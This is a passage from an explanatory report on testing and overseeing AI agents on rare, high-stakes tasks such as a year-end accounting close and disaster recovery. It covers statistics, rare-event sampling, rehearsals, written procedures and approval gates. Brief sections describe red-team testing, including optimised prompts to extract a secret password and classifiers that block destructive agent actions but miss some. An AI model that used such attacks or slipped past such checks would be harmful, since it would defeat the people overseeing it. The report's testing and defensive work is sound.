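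For a task that happens once a year, such as closing the annual accounts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate falls very slowly. It is 95% after one close without a failure, 45% after five and 26% after ten. Getting it down to 10% would take 29 years without a failure, and the firm would have replaced the agent many times by then. The firm could run 29 rehearsals on a copy of the system in a few days, but they are only as informative as the copy is realistic.

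If an agent has succeeded in all ten of its trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is 26%, but the actual rate is probably lower, especially if the agent also does well on similar work. A firm that treats those ten trials as proof of a 1% failure rate is relying on the evidence from similar work, because ten trials alone can't support that figure. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure.

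A software company could reach 300 closes quickly by pooling those its agent does for different customers. If the agent closed the books for 3,000 customers without an error, the rule would put the average failure rate below 0.1%. That average might not apply to a new customer with an unusual set-up.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested some types of maths problem on which they found no failures in a million trials, resampled from a large store of model answers. The top of their 99% confidence interval was 5.3 failures per million. The rule of three, which uses a less strict 95% confidence level, would give 3 per million.

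### Importance sampling

Measuring a low failure rate takes many more trials than showing that it is below a certain limit. To measure a rate p with a relative error of ε, a tester needs about 1/(pε²) trials. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 and the acceptable error is 10%, that comes to about 10 million trials.

*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of tests needed by testing rare cases more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to recover the true failure rate. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is a credit note in a foreign currency. The agent gets 40% of these wrong and all other invoices right, so its true failure rate is 0.04%. The firm can test at most 1,000 invoices.

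1. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one such credit note on average. It has a 67% chance of showing no failures at all.
2. The firm instead tests 500 of these credit notes and 500 other invoices. The agent gets about 200 of the credit notes wrong, a raw failure rate of 20%.
3. Credit notes make up half of the test but only a thousandth of real invoices. Each failure therefore gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002.
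4. The weighted total is 200 × 0.002, or 0.4 failures in 1,000 invoices. That is the true rate of 0.04%.

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.002 percentage points. A random sample would need more than 800,000 invoices to be as precise.

The gain is so large because all the failures are in one small group and the firm knew which group to test. If the agent also got 1% of ordinary invoices wrong, those invoices would account for nearly all its failures. Testing only 500 of them would then give a less precise overall estimate than a random sample, although the firm would still learn far more about credit notes. The weights also have to be right. If these credit notes were really one invoice in 200, the estimate would be five times too low.

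### Rare events in driving

Engineers who test self-driving cars faced this problem before those who test AI agents did. Liu and Feng call it the *curse of rarity*. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was at least as safe.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a self-driving car in a simulator. They modelled normal human driving from recordings of traffic on a California motorway, then placed the car among five simulated vehicles. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during each run.

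Nobody knew which combinations of speed, position and driver behaviour were dangerous, so the researchers searched for them with the *cross-entropy method*. It starts with a batch of ordinary simulations and picks out the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%. The next batch uses conditions closer to those, and the process repeats. The researchers then reweighted the results to match normal traffic. In their search, the simulated vehicles gradually boxed in the self-driving car, while those behind it went 20% faster.

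The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of random simulations. For one event with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, it reduced the standard error from 14.1 to 8.9 per million with 100,000 runs per method, a useful but modest improvement. When the researchers also counted the simulator's speed, they estimated a gain of 10 to 300 times over road testing per processor.

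Importance sampling becomes less reliable as situations become more complicated. Liu and Feng note that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such tests cover short scenes with few road users. A year-end close with thousands of entries also has many variables, so the same problem could arise there.

The estimate also depends on how accurately the simulator represents normal traffic, but O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the search can still find dangerous situations when that model is wrong. Similarly, if a search shows that a firm's agent fails whenever two subsidiaries use different currencies, the firm can fix the problem without knowing exactly how common it is.

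Later work has tried to predict danger as it develops. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024), Bai, Yang and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance that a system is about to fail, using data with more than 10,000 safe examples for each critical one. They tested it only on two simple simulations, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker.

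### Rare events in language models

Kim's team applied the cross-entropy method to language models. They took school maths problems and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The models' mistakes were concentrated in a few versions. On one problem about juggling balls, for instance, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred in versions where one particular fraction was 2/7.

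Concentrating on cases like these required up to 156 times fewer trials than random testing, though most gains were far smaller and a few settings showed none. The method worked best when each answer was the majority vote of many attempts, because voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes repeatedly. The method also revealed differences that ordinary scores would hide. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

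A failure can also be rare among a model's responses to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models internally to make harmful responses more likely, then reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and produced matching estimates. They also found that ordinary rewording of a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. If agents' mistakes are similarly sensitive, a firm that rewrites its closing instructions each year can't assume last year's results still hold.

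The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not require an altered model. It periodically shifts more of the sampling budget to unfinished responses that look likely to end in the rare event. It still requires access to the model's internal workings, which a firm that rents a model usually lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works without such access. It also points out that searches for extreme failures can show how a model fails without showing how likely that failure is.

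### Forecasts from near misses

Importance sampling deliberately causes failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that this may be dangerous even during testing if the failures are severe. As an alternative, they study a method developed by Jones and colleagues that forecasts rare failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing in ordinary tests.

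Jones's team starts with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it will show a particular unwanted behaviour. Even if a test produces no failures, some queries will have come closer to causing one than others. The researchers convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach each score. These points often lie close to a straight line, and extending it gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

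These invented figures show how the forecast works. The first two rows would come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two from extending the line.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

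Each tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent by a third. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues forecast both the highest failure probability of any single query and the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single response. The second can be high even if no query is especially risky. For example, if 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

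Tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, including tests of only 100 queries, this fell to 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as close if the true figure were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

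Applying the method to agents would take a lot of computation. In most of the misuse tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A year-end close has no single sentence to check, so a firm would have to run each version many times to estimate its failure probability. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate individual probabilities, which these forecasts could use as inputs.

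### When the test and the real work differ

Jones's method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The researchers suggest using queries from past use or a small trial release, but note that a trial does not account for changes over time. If the hypothetical firm tested its agent in October, the sample would be invoices and other routine work. Extending the line would forecast the worst invoice among 100,000, which reveals little about the December close. An emergency is even harder to forecast, because the firm can't look up last year's examples.

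The forecast can be too low even if the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that this tends to happen when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test happens to miss. In their example, users tried to extract a secret password from a model, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

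Real prompts caused the same kind of error. Schwarzer and Niekum gave 11 models user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that each response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for every model. Deliberately using different prompts in the test increased the error. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the password test contained only the mildest kind of attack.

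A better forecasting formula may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's results on common inputs reveal little about its results on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common inputs can succeed. They also prove that two sets of inputs can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases. The firm therefore can't replace trials of the close with any amount of invoice data unless the agent fails at both tasks for similar reasons.

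Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. But the training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kind, so it can't prepare a model for an emergency that nobody has thought to include. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current models probably have.

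Developers can also estimate failure rates by rerunning past work with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this with recent ChatGPT conversations and counting unwanted behaviours in the new model's replies. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not measure behaviours that occurred in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI says these rarer behaviours still require targeted tests.

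OpenAI also lists world events and seasonal shifts among the reasons that past conversations may not match future use, and it suggests using the most recent data available. That advice doesn't suit an annual task such as a year-end close. In November, the firm's data from the past month contains no year-end close, and its best example is nearly a year old. The firm would do better to replay last December's work and update it for any changes in the rules or accounts.

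Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a conversation, because the agent would act on live systems. OpenAI avoided this by having another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. It tested this on 120,000 runs of coding agents by its own employees. After OpenAI gave the simulating model more information, such as the original run and a copy of the code, an automated judge could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones. A firm with records of how its ordering system behaves during failures could use a similar simulation to rehearse a recovery without touching the real system.

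### Consistency when there is one real attempt

An average success rate describes what a firm will experience over thousands of invoices. With one close a year, the firm also needs to know how well a successful rehearsal predicts the real run. Rabanser and colleagues measure this property, which they call *outcome consistency*, by running an agent several times on the same task. If p is the fraction of runs that succeed, the task's score is:

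outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of rehearsals across ten sets of accounts. Agent A always succeeds on eight sets and always fails on the other two, so its consistency is 1. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every set, so its consistency is 0.36. The firm can rehearse agent A on this December's accounts and learn whether the real close will succeed, whereas agent B still has a 20% chance of failing the real close after a successful rehearsal.

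Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action between runs but take them in a different order. Order matters in an accounting close, where locking December before posting the last adjustments is a serious mistake.

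These results come from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, each run with a single harness. Five runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate of any one task well. By the exact version of the rule of three, an agent that succeeds in all five runs could still fail up to 45% of the time.

How much a task's length affects reliability depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave agents partial credit for the steps they completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, which is more like a year-end close, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

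Rabanser's team uses 12 metrics to measure four aspects of reliability, including consistency. *Robustness* is how well an agent copes with changed conditions. Most models did well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Recent models give more realistic confidence levels overall, but they have not consistently improved at distinguishing their successes from their failures. This limits how far a firm can use an agent's stated confidence in place of a track record.

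The fourth aspect is *safety*. Rabanser and colleagues score it separately so that an average can't hide severe failures, but agents whose violations differ in severity can still get the same safety score. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. A firm choosing between them would need the counts for each level of severity, which the researchers also publish for the customer-service benchmark.

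Recent models committed fewer violations on that benchmark, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 runs. Even if a model committed no severe violations in any of them, the upper limit on its severe violation rate would be about 2% by the rule of three, and higher if the repeated runs were not independent.

For some annual tasks, a firm can avoid relying on the agent to repeat a successful rehearsal. It could have the agent prepare the closing entries in a copy of the system, ask an accountant to check them, and then post those exact entries instead of running the agent again. It could also compare several rehearsals. If two runs on the same accounts produce different balances, at least one is probably wrong, and the accountant can start by checking the balances that differ. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because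 an agent can make the same mistake every time.

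## Choosing which rare tasks to rehearse, document and review

A firm can't test an agent on a rare task it doesn't know about, so it has to start by listing its rare tasks. It can then rehearse the most important ones, write procedures for them, decide where the agent must stop for approval, and give reviewers enough time. Researchers have tested written procedures in controlled trials. The case for rehearsal comes mainly from other industries, and much of the other advice rests on argument.

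### Listing the tasks

An agent's logs show only what it has already done, so they omit tasks that haven't come up yet, such as recovering from a first disaster or handling a contract that expires next year. A firm can find these tasks in its accounting and tax calendars, the renewal and notice dates in its contracts, and its recovery plans. The hypothetical firm's list might include the following tasks, with invented costs.

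| Task | Where the firm finds it | Last done | Can it undo a mistake? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the ordering system | Recovery plan | Never | Partly | $200,000 |
| Give notice on the warehouse lease | Contract | 4 years ago | No | $80,000 |
| Close the year's accounts | Accounting calendar | 11 months ago | Yes, unless someone closes the year permanently | $50,000 |
| Renew the domain name | Contract | 11 months ago | Usually, for a few weeks | $20,000 |

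The firm could rank the tasks by how much a mistake would cost, then move up any that it can't undo. A high-ranked task doesn't always need a rehearsal. Giving notice on a lease takes one letter on the right date, so a reminder to two people may be enough.

The time since a task was last done is a rough guide to how much has changed. Listing the changes is more direct. They might include a new model, a software upgrade, a new tax rule or the departure of the person who used to do the work. A quarterly task that the agent last did before an upgrade may need more attention than an annual task whose conditions are the same as last year.

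The case for keeping such a list is based only on argument, because no one appears to have studied whether firms that keep one have fewer failures.

### Rehearsing on past data and in copies

For the year-end close, the firm can restore a copy of its accounts from just before last December's close, run the agent on it, and compare the balances with those its auditors accepted. The firm should first remove last year's closing entries from the agent's memory and files, because the agent could otherwise copy them.

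A rehearsal on last year's accounts tests the agent only under last year's conditions. For a second rehearsal, the firm could alter the data by merging two departments, adding an account with no closing setting or applying a new tax rule. An accountant would then need to work out the correct balances only for the accounts that the change affects.

To rehearse a recovery, the firm has to break a copy of its ordering system, let the agent restore it, and check that every order is still there, because there is no correct answer from last year to compare the result with.

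The best-documented precedent is Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, which Google engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Google's account, *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes an annual multi-day exercise in which staff deliberately break live systems and keep key experts from helping. In one exercise, they simulated an earthquake near headquarters by shutting down a data centre and disconnecting the main campus.

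Several of the problems they found were in procedures that looked sound on paper:

- Google had a written plan for emergency communications. In the first exercise, exactly one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the call could hold only 40.
- A system for tracking approvals switched to another site as planned. It was useless there because all the important approvers were at the disconnected headquarters, and they were also the only people who could change the list of approvers.
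- A data centre running on generators needed a large amount of diesel. Nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

A firm could make the same discoveries by rehearsing with an agent. The fuel purchase also shows that an exercise can reveal rare tasks the firm forgot to list.

Google is describing its own programme, and its account includes no comparison with a period without drills. It acknowledges that the exercises occupy hundreds of staff for days and that some have caused real outages and lost revenue. Google recommends starting small, testing individual parts all year, and having a plan to reverse every test. It also warns that testing on a copy gives less realistic results if the copy is set up differently from the live system.

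A firm would save time by adopting one of Google's rules, which lets a team record a failure and skip a test if it knows its service can't pass. A team may not skip a test because it expects to pass.

#### Adding faults

Emergencies often break the tools an agent needs, so a rehearsal in which every tool works is too easy. Software companies have long caused faults on purpose to see how their systems respond. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces this practice to Netflix and applies it to agents.

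*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models in three harnesses on 25 tasks, using faults based on problems that programmers had reported in 1,774 public projects. Some faults returned an error, some returned a wrong value and some gave no reply. With the faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23.

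The agents still finished more than 90% of the tasks, but usually with much worse results. A firm that checked only whether its agent finished a rehearsal could therefore miss most of the damage. The larger model coped with faults no better than the smaller one, though both are far weaker than the best current models.

These results look much worse than those of Rabanser and colleagues, who found that most models handled tool failures well. The kind of fault may explain part of the difference. Rabanser's team gave each fault a 20% chance of occurring, so trying again would often have worked. In the tests by Iannillo's team, 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so the tool kept failing until someone repaired it. The researchers note that public bug reports contain more persistent faults than everyday use does. An agent would also face persistent faults in a disaster recovery.

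An interruption halfway through a task can also cause steps to be repeated or missed. For example, if the connection fails after the agent submits a closing entry but before it receives confirmation, trying again may post the entry twice, while continuing as if it had posted may leave it missing.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested two safeguards for this situation. The first gives each action an identifier so that the receiving system ignores repeated requests. The second, reconciliation, checks the receiving system's records after a crash to see what happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler set-ups each repeated the action 117 times, while the set-up with both safeguards never did.

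With reconciliation turned off, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A recovery rehearsal should therefore check both that no action happened twice and that the agent can determine which steps are complete. Xu replayed saved model outputs, so the differences came from the harness, and a better model alone would not have removed them.

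The full set of safeguards, which also included permission checks and tamper-evident records, ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest set-up. That slowdown could matter for a system that handles thousands of actions a minute, but it would hardly matter for one annual close.

### Written procedures and recordings

Many agents can now load a *skill*, a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and examples. The agent opens the folder only when the task comes up, which suits rare tasks because the instructions don't interfere with its other work.

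Skills have the strongest experimental support of any measure here. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills from human contributors. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. In finance and economics, the rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%.

Li's team suggest that skills help most in fields where public training text contains few specialised procedures. Skills improved agents' results by 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this difference, because agents without skills did slightly better in natural science than in software engineering. The result fits CloudAPIBench, where documentation helped most with rarely used calls, but Li's team did not sort their tasks by how often people do them.

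Skills with at most three parts did better than larger bundles. *SoK* (2026) reviews results from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which moderately detailed skills raised success by 18.8 points and exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9 points. Success rates were lower with skills on 16 of 84 tasks, so a firm should run its rehearsal both with and without the procedure.

Agents that had to write their own skills before starting a task had success rates 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with no skills, partly because some of the instructions they wrote were wrong but stated confidently. Notes from past attempts can be more useful. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) compared agents on 812 website tasks and found that two existing methods of learning from earlier tasks raised the success rate from 38.3% to 46.4% and 49.8%. For an accounting close, the agent could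 draft a procedure after a successful rehearsal, and an accountant could correct it.

#### Replaying a recording

A firm can go further and record the agent's actions, then repeat them without the model. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which does this in four steps.

1. The agent does the task once, and the software records every tool call.
2. The software rejects the recording if it contains an error message or a type of edit that it can't reliably repeat.
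3. It replaces details that will change, such as the date, with placeholders.
4. On later runs, it fills in the placeholders and repeats the calls in the same order.

LOOP replayed one recording 100 times and used the same tools in the same order each time. That makes the process predictable, but it doesn't show that the results were correct. LOOP doesn't check whether a tool's output still makes sense, can't choose different steps when circumstances differ, and repeats any flaw from the first run.

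The tests covered tasks that recur every five minutes to every 24 hours. For a task that runs every half hour, recording cuts monthly token use from 720,000 to 1,050. These figures imply that each ordinary run uses about 500 tokens, so recording an annual task of the same size would not save tokens until the third year. The saving would be negligible, and conditions could change in the year between runs.

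Recording might still suit a short annual task with fixed steps. It would be a poor fit for the year-end close, because the right steps depend on what has happened to the firm since the last close.

### Whether a procedure is still valid a year later

The closest test of this question used GitLab, a website where programmers store code and track their work. El Hattami's team had agents build up records of how to do 180 tasks on version 15.7, then use those records on later versions. The table compares their success on version 18.9 with that of agents that started fresh.

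| Method | Starting fresh | Using records from version 15.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

With the first two methods, using the old records gave worse results than using none. GitLab releases a new version every month, so these two versions are a little over three years apart. The drop was almost as large on version 16.11, released only 16 months after 15.7, where even the less affected of the two methods lost 10.6 points.

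SKILL.nb avoided the loss by checking conditions before and after each step. If the recorded code no longer works, the agent follows a written description of the step, and if that fails too, it works from the step's purpose. A firm can likewise include in its own procedures the purpose of each step and a way to confirm that it worked. The experiment covered changes in one website, though, and a firm's accounts, staff and tax rules can also change.

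Keeping procedures up to date is hard for agents too. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 105 software releases, chosen because they had made existing skills partly wrong. The median release left 92 outdated lines. The agents received the old skills and the full list of code changes, and were scored on how many outdated lines they corrected and how well they left the rest alone. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7% on a measure that combines the two. GPT-5.4 corrected about 75% of the outdated lines, but 44% of the lines it changed were not clearly outdated.

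Newer models would probably do better, and most releases may do less damage than these. But nothing warns the agent when an instruction goes out of date. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, most systems that store procedures don't retest them before using them.

A quick check before each run can catch some of the changes. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a program that lists what a skill depends on, such as a software version or a web address, and checks whether each item is still valid. It ignores details that the procedure mentions but doesn't depend on. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed, and with the best model it found 76% of known changes. Naming the broken assumption raised the success rate of first repair attempts from 10% to 78%.

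For the close, the firm could list the software version, the retained-earnings account, the legal entities and the approver's name at the top of the procedure. The agent would check each one in November, leaving time to fix any problems. The program in the trial missed about a quarter of the changes, so the firm would still need the rehearsal.

### Approval gates and unfamiliar cases

Asking a person to approve every action works badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default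 in Claude Code*.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant approval, but points out that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Cursor, which makes another programming agent, says only about 7% of chats in its similar mode are interrupted. Some of its business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The size of the improvement is unclear because the first figure is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions.

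These classifiers judge individual actions. A wrong closing entry looks like any other journal entry in the firm's own ledger, so a classifier for destructive actions would probably let it through. The firm also needs gates that depend on the task, and it can base them on its list.

| Kind of task | What the agent does alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, easy to undo | The whole task | Checks a sample afterwards |
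| Routine, hard to undo | Any action that passes an automatic check | Decides on blocked actions |
| Rare, easy to undo | The whole task | Checks the result before anyone relies on it |
| Rare, hard to undo | Prepares the changes in a copy | Approves those exact changes before they go live |
| Not on the list | Gathers information | Decides who should do the task |

Ten rare tasks a year, with perhaps three approvals each, would add about 30 approvals a year, few enough for someone to read each one properly. Reports of approval fatigue support having fewer approval gates, but no one appears to have tested arranging them by type of task.

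The last row of the table depends on recognising that a task is unfamiliar. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which reports on Anthropic's usage data, says that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, but this doesn't show that it asks at the right moments.

An agent's stated confidence is not a dependable guide either. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models' stated confidence generally distinguished successes from failures better than older models' did in customer service, but not in general research, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The researchers also asked for confidence only after the agent had finished, which would be too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

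Confidence estimates that are accurate overall can hide this weakness. Suppose the firm's agent reports 99% confidence on every task and succeeds on 98.96% of them. Its confidence looks almost perfectly accurate, but it fails 40% of the rare tasks.

The firm can therefore add rules to the harness that don't rely on the agent's judgement. The harness could stop the agent if a task isn't on the list, if the agent is about to use a tool or account that nobody has used for 90 days, or if a run takes far more steps than usual. Suppose these rules catch nine of the ten rare tasks and also stop 1% of the 9,990 routine ones. Reviewers would get 109 alerts a year, only nine of them for rare tasks, but two alerts a week is manageable. If the rules stopped 10% of routine tasks, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a year, and reviewers might start approving them without looking. These rules are based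 on reasoning rather than data, so the firm would have to test them on its own records.

### Planning for reviewers' time

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists as a concern that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout is an example, and simple arithmetic shows why such a backlog can last so long.

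Suppose reviewers can clear 60 requests an hour and usually receive 30. A failure at a cloud provider raises this to 300 an hour for two hours. The backlog grows by 240 an hour, so 480 requests are waiting when the surge ends. Arrivals then fall back to 30 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and takes 16 hours to clear. A request that arrives at the end of the surge waits eight hours for an answer.

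Doubling the number of reviewers cuts the backlog to 360. It also triples their spare capacity, from 30 an hour to 90, so they can clear that backlog in four hours. The firm could keep the extra reviewers on call instead of employing them all year.

Sorting the requests by urgency costs less. If one in ten is urgent, the surge brings 30 urgent requests an hour, which the usual reviewers could handle as they arrive using half their time. Many of the other requests may have the same cause, so one decision could settle hundreds of them. The firm should also decide in advance what an agent does while it waits for review, since an agent that stops halfway through a close could leave the accounts locked for everyone else.

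Year-end surges are easier to plan for because the firm knows the date. It can book accountants early or spread its subsidiaries' deadlines over several weeks.

#### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the firm has 200 hours a year for review. A routine task takes three minutes to check and a rare one takes eight hours, and a reviewer catches 70% of errors. The agent gets 1% of routine tasks wrong, at a cost of $50 per error, and 40% of the ten rare tasks wrong, at a cost of $50,000 per error.

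| Plan | Hours on routine tasks | Hours on rare tasks | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks only | 200 | 0 | $1,400 |
| One review of each rare task | 120 | 80 | $140,840 |
| Two reviews of each rare task | 40 | 160 | $182,280 |

An hour spent on routine tasks prevents $7 of losses, while an hour spent on the first review of a rare task prevents $1,750. Even if the agent failed only 1% of rare tasks, an hour of first review would still prevent about $44.

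The second review is worth less than the first because it can catch only errors that the first reviewer missed. The table's figures also depend on the two reviewers making mistakes independently, which the checkers at Millstone did not do. The firm might get more from spending those 80 hours on a rehearsal, which could find a fault early enough to correct the procedure. Under any plan, the firm should keep some routine checks because they are the quickest way to notice that a new model or software update has made the agent worse.

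### When a gate or an agent is the wrong choice

Requiring review before an agent acts can slow the response to an emergency. Suppose that during an outage an agent proposes a repair with a 10% chance of causing $200,000 of further damage, and a reviewer would catch 70% of such mistakes. The review prevents $14,000 of expected damage. If it takes half an hour and the outage costs $10,000 an hour, the delay costs $5,000 and the review is worthwhile. If the outage costs more than $28,000 an hour, the delay costs more than the review saves.

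For the most expensive outages, an engineer could approve a specific repair in advance, after a successful rehearsal. The approval would apply only if the agent can undo the repair and the conditions match those of the rehearsal. The agent could then act at once in a real outage and stop if anything was different. This is a reasonable extension of Google's experience with drills, but nobody appears to have tested it with agents.

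The firm also needs a way to get approval when the usual approver is unreachable, as in Google's simulated earthquake. It could name a deputy in another city who can approve spending up to a fixed limit. It should rehearse this too, since Google's staff couldn't find the emergency spending procedure when they needed it.

Some rare tasks are better left to people. Suppose an accountant needs 40 hours to do the year-end close. If the agent does it, the firm spends eight hours on review and perhaps 16 on rehearsing and updating the procedure. The agent saves 16 hours, or $960 at $60 an hour. If a mistake costs $50,000 and the agent's failure rate after review is two percentage points higher than the accountant's, the expected loss rises by $1,000, which is more than the saving. Doing the close would also keep the accountant in practice.

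The calculation changes for a company that runs the same close for thousands of customers, because it can spread the cost of rehearsals across them. It also changes when no qualified person is available, as may happen when a system fails at three in the morning. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that work with less supervision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

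If a task is expensive, irreversible and impossible to rehearse, the firm could have a practised person do it while the agent gathers documents, compares the plan with the written procedure and looks for missed steps. If the firm has no practised person, it can hire someone who does the task often, such as an accountant with 40 clients or a data recovery specialist.
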